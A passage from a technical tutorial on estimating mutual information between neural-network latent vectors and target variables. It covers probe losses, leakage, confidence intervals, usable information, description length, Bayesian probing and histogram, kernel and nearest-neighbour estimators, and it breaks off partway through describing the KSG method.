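The first term, H(F|Q), is the uncertainty about F that remains given only the probe's output Q. The second is the calibration error. Since Q is a function of Z, the data-processing inequality implies that H(F|Q) is at least H(F|Z). Recalibration can remove the calibration error, but reducing H(F|Q) requires a better probe.

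Accuracy can also miss information completely. Suppose a detector fault F occurs in 10% of inputs, and Z divides the inputs into two groups. One group contains 20% of the inputs and has a fault rate of 40%, while the other has a fault rate of 2.5%. "No fault" is the best guess in both groups, so the best accuracy is 90% with or without Z. But knowing Z lowers the entropy of F from 0.469 to 0.329 bits, a reduction of 30%.

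The choice of score also matters in practice. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) trained probes with more than 10,000 combinations of settings to predict parts of speech. They measured each probe's advantage over a randomised control task in both accuracy and cross-entropy. In English, French and Spanish, the rank correlation between the two measures was between 0.06 and 0.18. Values this close to zero mean that the two measures rank the probes very differently, although Zhu and Rudzicz treated these correlations as a strong baseline.

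### Continuous targets

For a continuous target, the simplest probe outputs a single number as its prediction. The previous section used the mean squared error (MSE) of such a prediction to bound the conditional entropy:

$$h(F|Z) \le \tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\,\mathrm{MSE})$$

The proof has three steps. First, for a fixed value z, let p be the density of F given z, with variance v(z), and let g be the Gaussian density with the same mean and variance. The logarithm of g is a quadratic function of f, so its average under p depends only on p's mean and variance. Since g has the same mean and variance, −∫p log₂ g equals the entropy of g, which is ½ log₂(2πe v(z)). The KL divergence between p and g is this quantity minus the entropy of p, and it can't be negative, so the entropy of p is at most ½ log₂(2πe v(z)).

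Next, we average over z. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log₂ v(z) is at most the logarithm of the average variance. Finally, the best prediction under squared error is the mean of F given z. Its MSE equals the average variance, and every other prediction has a higher MSE.

Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024) use this bound in *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations* to justify training networks on squared error when the aim is to minimise conditional entropy. For a target with d components, the factor in front of the logarithm should be d/2, with the MSE averaged over the components. The theorem in their appendix has ½, which is correct only for d = 1.

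The bound is an equality only if F is Gaussian at each z with the same variance everywhere, and the probe predicts the mean. Otherwise it can be very loose. Suppose F is standard Gaussian, and its size can be recovered from Z to within an error of 0.01 but its sign can't. This could happen with a particle's curvature if the latent space didn't encode the direction of the bend. Given Z, the distribution of F has two narrow peaks, one positive and one negative. The best single prediction is zero, halfway between them, and its MSE is the full variance of F. The bound then implies only that Z carries at least zero bits about F, though it actually carries about 5.6.

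The bound also loosens when some predictions are much more precise than others. If half the inputs have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other half have a standard deviation of 1, the large errors dominate the MSE, and the bound overestimates h(F|Z) by 1.17 bits.

A probe that outputs a whole density avoids both problems. It might output a mean and a width for each input, or a mixture of several Gaussians if F can have more than one likely value. The identity relating log loss, conditional entropy and KL divergence also holds for densities. A probe that always outputs a Gaussian of the same width, with the width set to fit the errors, gives the MSE bound. Another option is to divide F into fairly narrow bins and train a discrete probe.

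To turn any of these losses into mutual information, the researcher also needs h(F). Replacing each value of F with a Gaussian value of the same rank, as described earlier, gives h(F) a known value.

### Weak probes and overfitting

A weak probe, whether too simple or trained on too little data, has a large KL divergence, so it overestimates H(F|Z) and underestimates the mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues estimated that, given BERT's vectors, 0.10 bits of uncertainty remained about parts of speech in Czech and 0.76 bits in Marathi. They had about 1.17 million words of Czech for training but only 2,997 of Marathi. Some of the gap may come from the languages or from BERT, but these two estimates alone aren't enough to separate that from the effect of the smaller training set.

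Comparisons between latent spaces suffer from the same problem. Zhu and Rudzicz rearranged the identity as

$$L(q) = H(F) - I(F;Z) + \mathbb{E}\big[D(p\,\|\,q)\big]$$

One latent space can therefore have a lower loss than another because it contains more information, or because the probe came closer to the true probabilities. Each loss is an upper bound on a conditional entropy, but the difference between two losses is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the difference between the conditional entropies.

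Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's vector for a word almost certainly identifies the word, so by the data-processing inequality it can't contain less information than the fastText vector. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the probe had a higher loss on BERT's vectors. In Turkish, the loss was 0.36 bits for BERT and 0.23 for fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this contradiction to finite training sets, which left a larger KL divergence for BERT.

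Overfitting lowers a probe's training loss and raises its test loss. A flexible enough probe can memorise every training pair and reach a training loss near zero, even if the labels are random. Anyone using that loss to estimate the conditional entropy would conclude that Z determines F. On new data, the same probe is usually overconfident, so its test loss overestimates the conditional entropy.

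Other estimators that train neural networks are affected too. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) tracked several of them on a finite dataset whose true mutual information was 4 bits. The training estimates started below the true value and rose as the networks fitted finer details of the sample.

Choosing the best probe by its test loss is a milder form of overfitting. If the test losses of 50 equally good probes had independent errors, the lowest would fall on average about 2.2 standard errors below the true value. The bias is smaller in practice because all the probes are tested on the same pairs, and choosing the probe on a separate validation set removes it.

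An overfitted probe can also produce a negative estimate, as in the last row of the calibration table. *ML-PWS* (2025), which describes a method for experimental time series, notes that a negative value means the model's error exceeds the true information. The bound is still valid but useless, since mutual information is never negative. The remedy is more data, stronger regularisation or recalibration. It is also worth including a candidate probe that ignores Z and outputs the overall frequencies of F, since it would score about zero.

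### Errors in H(F)

Huang and colleagues generated synthetic scenes for some of their datasets, so they could calculate the entropy of the target, H(F), from the known probabilities. Most researchers have to estimate it from the observed frequencies. This plug-in estimate is too low on average, by about (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits for K possible values and N samples. For 16 parts of speech and 25,000 words, the error is only 0.0004 bits.

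The error becomes serious when F has many possible values. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) tested the plug-in estimate on lists of independent yes/no values, using 1,000 samples. The estimate began to fall below the true entropy at about eight entries per list and levelled off at log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, while the true entropy kept growing. Underestimating H(F) also lowers the estimate of mutual information, so the lower bound still holds on average.

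Mutual information can be estimated by subtracting the probe's loss from an estimate of H(F). If that estimate is the cross-entropy of a second probabilistic model, trained to predict F without Z, the result can be too high or too low. The second model's cross-entropy is an upper bound on H(F), which raises the result, while the probe's loss is an upper bound on H(F|Z), which lowers it. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, therefore describe the difference as neither an upper nor a lower bound. In one of their tests on Gaussian data, the difference was 6.04 bits when the true value was 5.96. For randomly paired news articles, where the true value should be close to zero, it was −2.38 bits.

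*Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) calls the estimated entropy without Z minus the estimated entropy with Z a lower bound because both entropies are overestimates. That argument fails because overestimating the entropy without Z raises the difference. The difference is a lower bound if the model without Z is the average of the probe's probabilities over Z, because averaging over Z can't increase the KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions.

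H(F) and the loss must also describe the same population. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on equal numbers of faulty and normal inputs, takes H(F) = 1 bit from that set, and tests on a population with 10% faults. A probe that ignores Z and outputs a 10% chance of a fault has a loss of 0.469 bits. Subtracting this loss from H(F) gives 0.531 bits of information, all of it spurious. Calculating H(F) from the test pairs avoids this error.

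### Leakage between related samples

Leakage occurs when the training set contains information about the test pairs that would not be available for new cases. It makes the loss too low, sometimes far below H(F|Z).

Particle tracking is especially vulnerable to leakage between the training and test sets. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 particles with ten hits each, and a researcher randomly assigns 80% of the hits to training and the rest to testing. Almost every test hit then has other hits from the same particle in the training set. Since the network was trained to group hits from the same particle, their latent vectors should be close together. A flexible probe can therefore predict a test hit's momentum by copying the momentum of the nearest training hit. Its test loss would be low even if Z contained no information about the momentum of a new particle.

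The solution is to split the data by group, so that all hits from one particle go into the same set. If particles from the same collision share properties, the split should be by collision. For text, whole documents may be the right groups.

Splitting by group is impossible when F is the group itself. Bouchacourt and colleagues could train their main network on one set of people and test it on others, but they had to train their classifier on some photographs of each person before it could recognise that person in new ones. In such cases, near-identical photographs should still stay in the same set.

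A common check is to shuffle the values of F among the inputs and repeat the whole procedure, which should give an estimate of zero information or slightly less. Gowri and colleagues ran a similar test on their estimator, using pairs of interacting proteins. The real pairs gave about 0.8 bits for one type of interaction and 2.8 bits for another, while 20 random shuffles gave averages close to zero.

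Ordinary shuffling can't detect leakage between related samples, however, because it gives hits from the same particle different labels. A better test is to toss a coin for each particle and use the result as the target for all its hits. The result can't be predicted for a new particle, so a probe that scores well above zero is recognising particles it saw in training.

### Sampling noise and confidence intervals

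The expected loss over the whole population is an upper bound on H(F|Z), but the average loss on a finite test set can be lower than H(F|Z) by chance, even without leakage. With 100 independent test pairs, the 0.8 probe from the calibration table has an average loss below H(F|Z), which is 0.469 bits, whenever seven or fewer of its guesses are wrong. This happens in about one test set in five. With 10,000 pairs it almost never happens, because the expected loss is 0.053 bits above H(F|Z) and the standard error is only 0.006 bits.

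McAllester and Stratos give a confidence interval for the expected loss that makes no assumption about the distribution of the data. The N test pairs must be independent of each other and of the probe's training, and the loss on a single pair must never exceed some maximum, B. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the expected loss is within

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of the test average. To guarantee a maximum, the researcher can mix a small uniform probability into the probe's output. For a target with two values, a mixture of 99.8% probe and 0.2% uniform keeps every probability at or above 0.001. The loss is then at most 10 bits, and the mixing adds no more than 0.003 bits to the average.

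For 10,000 pairs, the 95% interval is ±0.14 bits. An ordinary interval based on the standard error would be about ±0.02 bits for the calibrated probe in the table. The ordinary interval is more useful in most cases, but it can be too narrow if the probe is occasionally very confident and wrong. An error that occurs once in 10,000 cases will be missing from about nine out of ten test sets of 1,000 pairs. An unbounded probe can have a loss of 1,000 bits on such an error, which would add 0.1 bits to the expected loss. Capping the loss removes this risk.

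Both intervals assume independent pairs. Ten hits from one particle may all be easy to predict or all be hard, so they can carry less information than ten independent observations. In the extreme case where all ten hits from each particle have the same loss, 10,000 hits from 1,000 particles give the same precision as 1,000 independent hits, and the standard error is 3.2 times what the usual formula gives.

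The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can account for dependence between hits from the same particle if it resamples whole particles. Each repetition keeps the probe fixed and draws particles at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. It includes all of a particle's hits each time that particle is drawn, then recalculates the average loss, H(F) and their difference. After about 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the values for each quantity form an approximate confidence interval, which tends to be too narrow when the test set has only a few particles.

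This interval does not include variation from retraining the probe. Zhu and Rudzicz averaged their test results over four random seeds, which reduces the effect of the probe's initial weights. Repeating the whole procedure with different group splits shows how much the result depends on the training data.

Suppose the interval for the probe's expected loss runs from 0.50 to 0.54 bits. This supports the claim that H(F|Z) is at most 0.54 bits, but not that it is at least 0.50 bits, because a better probe might achieve a lower loss. A larger test set narrows the interval but doesn't bring the probe's expected loss closer to H(F|Z).

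## What a limited probe can extract

A stronger probe brings the loss closer to H(F|Z). But for many networks, H(F|Z) equals H(F|X), the uncertainty about F that remains given the whole input. A perfect probe would then give the same score at every layer, so the score would contain no information about what the network had computed.

### Distinct inputs and distinct vectors

Pimentel and colleagues proved this for BERT, assuming that BERT is a fixed function of the sentence, that no two sentences produce the same vectors, and that the vectors have unlimited precision. The second assumption is plausible because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. Even if we drew each sentence's vector at random from a Gaussian distribution, the probability that any two would coincide would be zero.

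Write the network as Z = g(X). If g never sends two inputs to the same vector, it has an inverse, g⁻¹, that recovers the input. Applying the data-processing inequality twice gives

$$I(F;X) \ge I(F;Z) \ge I(F;g^{-1}(Z)) = I(F;X)$$

The first inequality holds because Z is a function of X, and the second because g⁻¹(Z) is a function of Z. Both ends of the chain are equal, so I(F;Z) = I(F;X).

The proof doesn't depend on training or grammar, so it also applies to a network with random weights, as long as the vectors stay distinct. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe measures a property of language, not of BERT. Suppose one perfect probe is given BERT's vector for a word in its sentence and another is given only the word, W. The difference between their scores is I(F;X|W), the information that the rest of the sentence adds about the word's part of speech, and it would be the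 same for any other network with distinct vectors.

### A parity example

Suppose a network's input is four independent fair bits, and F is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. F has an entropy of 1 bit. The first layer copies the input, so its output Z determines F and H(F|Z) = 0.

A linear probe can't extract any of this information. Its log-odds are a weighted sum of the four values plus an offset, and its expected log loss is a convex function of the weights and offset, so any point where the slope is zero is a minimum. The point where the weights and offset are all zero is one. F is balanced, so the slope there with respect to the offset is zero, and the slope with respect to each weight is proportional to the covariance between F and the corresponding bit. These covariances are all zero because, whatever the value of any one bit, the other three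 make F odd or even equally often. The best linear probe therefore ignores Z, outputs 0.5 and has a loss of 1 bit.

A small neural network succeeds. Let s be the number of ones among the four bits, and let four ReLU units compute hⱼ = max(0, s − j) for j = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Then

$$F = h_0 - 2h_1 + 2h_2 - 2h_3$$

For s = 3, this gives 3 − 4 + 2 − 0 = 1, as it should. An output layer can turn the result into log-odds as large as we like, so the loss can be arbitrarily close to zero.

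Suppose the original network has these four units as its second layer. A linear probe on the second layer can have a loss close to zero, while a linear probe on the first layer can do no better than 1 bit, even though H(F|Z) is zero at both layers. A probe strong enough to contain the four units itself can score the same on either layer.

### Where distinctness fails

The countability argument works for text but doesn't cover continuous inputs, which many physical inputs are. If the inputs fill a region with more dimensions than the latent space, a network built from continuous functions must map some different inputs to the same vector. The tracking network avoids this because it turns three coordinates into 12 numbers. A network that compresses a 1,000-pixel detector image into 10 numbers can keep all its inputs distinct only if the images vary in at most 10 independent ways.

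Finite precision also limits how many inputs can have distinct latent vectors. A vector of ten 32-bit numbers can take at most 2³²⁰ values, while there are about 2¹⁵⁶¹ sequences of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Some of those sequences must therefore share a vector, though perhaps no two in the dataset do.

A network's output is often much narrower than its hidden layers. *What do your logits know?* (2026) examines how much of the information in a language model's hidden states survives in its logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens. The logits can preserve a lot because they usually outnumber the hidden coordinates, but a single token chosen from 50,000 can carry at most about 15.6 bits.

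When a layer merges inputs, H(F|Z) can exceed H(F|X), and the difference is the information about F that the layer discarded. In the parity example, a layer that keeps only three of the four bits leaves F as uncertain as a fair coin flip, so no probe, however large, can predict it better than chance. A strong probe can therefore help distinguish information that a narrow latent space lacks from information that is only hard to extract.

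### The dispute over probe size

John Hewitt and Percy Liang argued in 2019 that a probe's high accuracy alone can't show that a network encodes linguistic structure, because a strong probe may have just learned the task itself. They favoured probes that do well on the real task but poorly on a control task with random labels.

Pimentel and colleagues called the choice between a probe learning the task from Z and Z containing the information a false one, because the two do not differ in terms of mutual information. They therefore advised using the strongest probe available.

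Zhu and Rudzicz used the loss identity from the previous section to defend Hewitt and Liang, arguing that a low loss can come either from an informative latent space or from a probe that has learned the task well. But even a perfect probe can't have an expected loss below H(F|Z), so a probe can't achieve a low loss just by learning the task well if the latent space lacks the information.

The parity example shows why the two sides disagreed. A probe with four ReLU units has a loss close to zero on the first layer. Pimentel and colleagues would correctly conclude that the layer contains the information. Hewitt and Liang could reply, also correctly, that the layer only copied its input and the probe computed the parity. Pimentel and colleagues wanted to estimate I(F;Z), which depends on the best possible probe. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of the computation the network had already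 done, which can only be measured with a limited probe.

Their disagreement about ELMo, an earlier language model, reflects the same difference. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's second layer was no better than vectors for isolated words at predicting parts of speech when they used a neural probe, but was better when they used a linear one. They took this as evidence for using the simpler, linear probe. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the linear result may show that the information is more accessible in ELMo, but does not show that it is absent from the word vectors.

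*Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that learned part of a task itself. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, on logic and mathematics problems. Their probe, a linear classifier combined with a small trainable change to the model's input embeddings, predicted the correct answer from a final-layer vector before the model generated any text. On the easiest multiple-choice problems in MuseD, a set of deduction tasks, its accuracy was 100% with the trained model and 57% with a randomly initialised one, compared with 25% for guessing. The paper describes the random baseline as close to guessing, which is true of most of its tasks but not this one. An untrained model has learned nothing about deduction, so the probe must have gained those 32 points over guessing from its own training examples.

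Pimentel and colleagues accepted that ease of extraction matters and called for a formal definition of it. Counting a probe's layers isn't enough, because a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if the layer is wide enough.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined information relative to a stated family of probes. Call the family V. The lowest expected loss that its members can approach is

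$$H_V(F|Z) = \inf_{q\in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(F|Z)\big]$$

Let H_V(F|∅) be the same quantity when the probes receive an empty input in place of Z. The usable information, or V-information, is

$$I_V(Z\to F) = H_V(F|\varnothing) - H_V(F|Z)$$

If V contains every possible probe, the usable information equals the mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, the first layer of the parity network has 0 bits of usable information about F and the second has 1 bit.

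Xu and colleagues motivated the definition with encrypted messages. An intercepted message may have high mutual information with an opponent's plans, but it is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. Decrypting it raises the usable information, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out, but not the mutual information.

Usable information can therefore increase from one layer to the next, which the data-processing inequality rules out for mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing makes existing information easier to use without adding any. In the parity network, the second layer even loses information about the input, because it depends only on the number of ones. That number has an entropy of 2.03 bits, compared with 4 bits for the input.

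A processing step can't increase the usable information if the probe family V can already perform that step itself, meaning that V contains every probe that applies the step and then a member of V. A linear layer therefore can't increase the information available to an unrestricted linear probe, but a ReLU layer can.

For a discrete target, a linear probe with a free offset can reproduce the overall frequencies of F, so H_V(F|∅) = H(F), and the usable information is at most the mutual information. This bound isn't guaranteed for continuous predictions. Let V be the family of probes that output a Gaussian whose mean is a linear function of Z and whose width is the same for all inputs. The best such probe has an expected loss of ½ log₂(2πe MSE), and without Z the MSE is the variance of F. Subtracting the loss with Z from the loss without it gives ½ log₂(1/(1 − R²)), the earlier formula for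 converting R² into bits. The formula gives the usable information for this family exactly, whatever the distribution of F. It gave the fair coin more than its 1 bit of entropy because a Gaussian describes a coin poorly, so much of the apparent gain came from the poor baseline. Xu and colleagues note that another choice of family gives R² itself.

Usable information is defined for the whole population, so it doesn't depend on how many examples it takes to find the best probe in the family. Two layers can have the same usable information even if finding the best probe takes ten examples for one and ten million for the other.

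### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured that learning effort in bits. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the latent vectors for N inputs, but only the sender has the values of F. The sender wants to transmit those values in as few bits as possible. One method, the online code, works as follows:

1. Divide the inputs into blocks that end at positions n₁, n₂ and so on up to N.
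2. Send the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per value if F has K possible values.
3. Let both sides train identical probes on all the values sent so far.
4. Use the probe's probabilities to encode the next block, at a cost of −log₂ q(f|z) bits per value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the receiver has every value.

If qⱼ is the probe trained on the first nⱼ examples and there are S blocks, the total length is

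$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1\log_2 K - \sum_{j=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{i=n_j+1}^{n_{j+1}} \log_2 q_j(f_i|z_i)$$

The sender never transmits the probe's weights, because the receiver can reproduce them by training on the same data. If F is easy to learn from the latent space, the code is short, because the probe predicts well after only a few blocks. To compare datasets of different sizes, researchers can divide the code's length by that of the uniform code, N log₂ K. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses this ratio to measure how much language models compress information about gender.

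The code lengths for parity can be calculated exactly if the probe is a lookup table and each block contains one input. The table outputs 0.5 for a vector it hasn't seen and the recorded value of F for one it has, so each new vector adds 1 bit to the code and each repeated vector adds nothing. The first layer has 16 possible vectors, so its code length is 16 bits once all of them have appeared. The second layer has five, one for each possible number of ones in the input, so its code length is 5 bits. The accuracy eventually reaches 100% on both layers.

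Voita and Titov also compared real labels with random ones. Probes can memorise random labels for words and predict them about as accurately as real parts of speech, but the random labels need a longer code. How much longer depends on the latent space and the probe. Suppose we toss a coin for each of the 16 inputs in the parity example and keep the results as fixed labels. On the first layer, the lookup table needs 16 bits for these labels, the same as for parity. On the second layer, inputs with the same number of ones can have different random labels, which leaves an average of about 0.71 bits of uncertainty per input. The random labels of 1,000 inputs therefore need more than 700 bits, compared with 5 bits for parity.

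If we toss a new coin every time an input appears, nothing can be learned and 1,000 labels cost 1,000 bits on either layer. The total description length then consists entirely of noise. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, separate noise from learning by subtracting N times the final model's test loss:

$$\text{EDL} = L_{\text{online}} - N\,L_{\text{test}}$$

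For the repeated coin tosses, this excess description length is close to zero. For parity it is 16 bits on the first layer and 5 on the second, because the final loss is zero. Donoway and colleagues developed the measure to study fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. They proved that it is non-negative on average if no training step is expected to increase the loss on new data. A related measure, surplus description length, instead subtracts the lowest achievable loss, which researchers rarely know.

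The excess is small when F is easy to extract, but also when a probe learns nothing. The final test loss separates the two cases. The code length also depends on the order of the examples, so comparisons between layers should use the same order or average over several.

### Bayesian mutual information

Description length adds up the cost of learning over a whole dataset. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, instead ask how much information a probe can extract after training on N examples. They treat the probe as a Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior distribution over its parameters and updates it using a dataset d_N. The agent has one set of probabilities for F without Z and another for F given Z. The entropy after seeing Z is

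$$H_\theta(F|Z,d_N) = -\sum_{z,f} p(z,f)\,\log_2 p_\theta(f|z,d_N)$$

where p is the true distribution and p_θ is the agent's prediction. H_θ(F|d_N) is the same kind of average for the predictions made without Z. The Bayesian mutual information is the difference:

$$I_\theta(Z\to F\,|\,d_N) = H_\theta(F|d_N) - H_\theta(F|Z,d_N)$$

Both terms are cross-entropies, so wrong predictions increase them. This is why conditioning on Z can raise the entropy. Pimentel and Cotterell give an example that is easy to calculate for two independent fair coins, F and Z. Before seeing any data, the agent expects the coins to match and gives the matching value a probability of 2/3. Without Z, it gives each value of F a probability of 1/2, and its entropy is 1 bit. With Z, it gives the actual value 2/3 half the time and 1/3 the other half, so its entropy is

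$$-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac23 - \tfrac12\log_2\tfrac13 = 1.085\text{ bits}$$

The Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits, although the true mutual information is zero. The agent would have done better to ignore Z. If we calculated the entropy of the agent's own predictions, without comparing them with the true frequencies, it would fall to 0.918 bits and Z would seem informative.

In the previous section, a negative estimate was a valid but useless lower bound on mutual information. Interpreted as Bayesian mutual information, the same number means that the latent vectors made predictions worse with this training set and this prior.

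The lookup table from the parity example is a Bayesian agent whose prior treats the label of each latent vector as a separate fair coin. If it already knows that F is balanced, its average Bayesian mutual information is the probability that it has seen the next vector before:

| Training examples | First layer (bits) | Second layer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
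| 50 | 0.96 | 0.995 |

Both columns approach 1 bit, but the second layer's does so with much less training data. Adding up the shortfall from 1 bit at every training-set size, starting from zero, gives 16 bits for the first layer and 5 for the second, which are the description lengths calculated above.

With more data, Bayesian mutual information converges to the true mutual information if the agent's prior allows for the true distribution, and otherwise to usable information, under some technical conditions. The score of a linear agent on the first layer therefore converges to zero. Before that, the score is negative whenever the agent has nonzero weights, because they raise the expected loss above 1 bit. Description length keeps growing with the dataset if F is noisy given Z. Pimentel and Cotterell regard the convergence of Bayesian mutual information as an advantage, but it also means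 that the ranking of two latent spaces may change with N.

Pimentel and Cotterell's experiments on parts of speech and grammatical relations used English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, with 50 training-set sizes from one example to the full dataset. They compared vectors from BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and fastText, as well as a random vector for each word. For English parts of speech, the random vectors slowly approached the fastText score. This agrees with the theory, since both identify the word and so have the same true mutual information with F. For English grammatical relations, the three BERT-like models scored below zero when data were scarce, while fastText scored above zero. With plenty of English data, ALBERT had the highest scores. Pimentel and Cotterell approximated the Bayesian calculation with the single most probable set of weights, so in practice these were learning curves for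 ordinary regularised probes.

### Usable information across the layers of a language model

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, measured usable information at each layer of several language models, including Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They gave each model a passage and a question from CounterFact, a dataset of altered facts. The target variable was the answer in the passage, even when it contradicted what the model had learned in training.

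They read each layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's own final output step to an intermediate layer. In the Llama models, some intermediate layers generally contained more usable information than the final one. In the other models, usable information rose through some of the layers and then levelled off or fell.

The study plots these curves without listing their values, but it does give scores for answers taken from the best-performing layer instead of the final one:

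| Model | Questions | Final layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | All | 54.32 | 70.76 |
| Llama2-7B | Passage agrees with the model's knowledge | 90.90 | 86.86 |
| Llama2-7B | Other passages | 42.53 | 66.47 |
| Llama3.1-8B | All | 57.72 | 67.52 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Passage agrees with the model's knowledge | 90.05 | 86.41 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Other passages | 45.98 | 59.97 |

The improvement comes entirely from passages that don't match the model's existing knowledge. One likely explanation is that the later layers bring in facts from training that compete with the passage. The fall in usable information therefore applies to this target variable and doesn't show that the later layers are less informative in general.

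Yuan and colleagues used a probe family with only one member, the model's fixed output step, instead of training a separate probe for each layer. The output step suits the final layer best, so it probably underestimates the information in earlier ones. This bias strengthens the finding that some intermediate layers score higher than the final layer. But it makes the rise across the early layers ambiguous, because the information may already have been there in a form the output step couldn't read.

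*Learning to Read Out* (2026) shows how much usable information a fixed output step can miss. It reads hidden states from early in the training of Pythia-1B, a small language model, with the output step from later in training. For hidden states from training step 256, the output step from training step 1,000 lowered the next-token loss by 1.50 nats (2.16 bits) compared with the model's own output step at the time. For training step 512, the improvement was 0.22 bits. Each comparison used the same hidden states, so the extra usable information came entirely from reading them better.

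### Naming the probe and the training set

A limited probe's score must be reported with the probe family and the number of training examples. A linear probe trained on 10,000 examples may extract no information about parity from the first layer even though the layer contains some, so the result should be stated as a finding about that probe. The description should include enough detail for someone else to train the same probe, including the number and width of any hidden layers, the regularisation and the stopping rule.

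Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to avoid this dependence on the probe. They objected that probe losses vary with the probe's capacity and the amount of data, so they compressed groups of hidden states into discrete codes and calculated the mutual information between the codes by counting. But the result still depends on a trained compressor and on the number of codes, since with K codes it can't exceed log₂ K bits. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore interpret only comparisons within a single experiment, not the absolute values.

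Reporting results from several probes is often more useful than looking for a neutral one. For instance, *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) applies linear regression, neural networks and boosted decision trees to every layer. If a linear probe and a strong one both do well, the information is present and linearly accessible. If only the strong probe does well, the information is present but less accessible, as in the first layer of the parity network. If neither does well, a learning curve can show whether the strong probe needs more data. If its loss is still falling at the largest training-set size, it is too early to conclude that the information is missing.

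## Density, nearest-neighbour and neural estimators, and the limits of dimension

A probe estimates the conditional entropy by predicting F from Z. Other estimators instead compare how often values of F and Z co-occur with how often they would if F and Z were independent. These estimators differ mainly in how they estimate probabilities from a finite sample, and all of them can fail when the latent space has many dimensions.

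### Histograms

The simplest method divides each axis into bins, counts the samples in every cell and puts the frequencies into Shannon's formulas. Wide bins hide the relation between F and Z, while narrow bins leave too few samples in each cell. *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability* (Piras, Peiris and colleagues, 2023) warns that the result depends heavily on the bin width, which the researcher has to choose.

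The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of axes. The tracking network's latent space has 12 coordinates, and a continuous target adds a thirteenth axis. Twenty bins on each axis make 20¹³ cells, or about 8 × 10¹⁶. A million samples can fill at most one cell in 80 billion.

A histogram of N samples has at most N occupied cells, so its entropy can't exceed log₂ N. For a million samples, this limit is 19.9 bits, while a uniform distribution over all the cells has an entropy of 56.2 bits. If every sample has its own latent cell, any target appears fully encoded, as with the very narrow bins described earlier.

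This failure begins at surprisingly few dimensions. Suppose F is a fair coin that has nothing to do with Z, and we have 10,000 samples spread evenly over 20 bins per latent coordinate. The true mutual information is zero, but the histogram gives these averages:

| Latent coordinates | Cells | Samples per cell | Estimated information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 500 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 400 | 25 | 0.03 |
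| 3 | 8,000 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 1.00 |

When the cells are well filled, applying the earlier formula for the bias of an entropy estimate to H(F), H(Z) and H(F,Z) gives the bias of the mutual information estimate. For independent variables with K_F and K_Z values, the estimate is too high by (K_F − 1)(K_Z − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. Increasing the number of target bins from two to 20 therefore multiplies the bias by 19.

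### Kernel density estimates

A kernel density estimate places a small bump, usually a Gaussian, on each sample and averages the bumps to get a smooth density. The researcher estimates p(f,z), p(f) and p(z) this way, then averages log₂[p(f,z)/(p(f)p(z))] over the samples.

The user chooses the bandwidth, which is the width of the bumps. Smoothing has the same effect on the density as adding independent noise to F and Z. Suppose both are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, which gives them 0.74 bits of mutual information. A bandwidth of 0.5 raises each variance to 1.25 and lowers the correlation to 0.64, so the smoothed density has only 0.38 bits. With a bandwidth of 0.1, it has 0.71 bits.

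A tiny bandwidth causes the opposite error. Each sample receives density only from its own bump. The estimate of p(f,z) is the bump's height divided by N, while p(f)p(z) is the same height divided by N². Their ratio is N for every sample, so the estimated information is log₂ N regardless of the data. A common remedy is to choose the bandwidth that maximizes the likelihood of held-out samples, to which isolated bumps would give almost no probability.

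In many dimensions there may be no good bandwidth. If samples fill a 12-dimensional cube evenly, a smaller cube that contains 1% of them must be 68% as wide as the whole. A bump that reaches even a few neighbours therefore blurs most of the range. Eslam Abdelaleem, Michael Martini and Ilya Nemenman give a general version of this argument in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*. If each coordinate has range A and the finest detail in the density has size a, an accurate estimate needs far more than (A/a)^K samples, where K is the combined number of dimensions of the two variables. They note that traditional methods often fail when K exceeds about ten.

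### Nearest neighbours

Alexander Kraskov, Harald Stögbauer and Peter Grassberger published a method in 2004 that adjusts its scale to the local density of samples. Their estimator, known as KSG, works as follows:

1. For each sample, find the k nearest neighbours, where the distance between two samples is the larger of their distance in F and their distance in Z.
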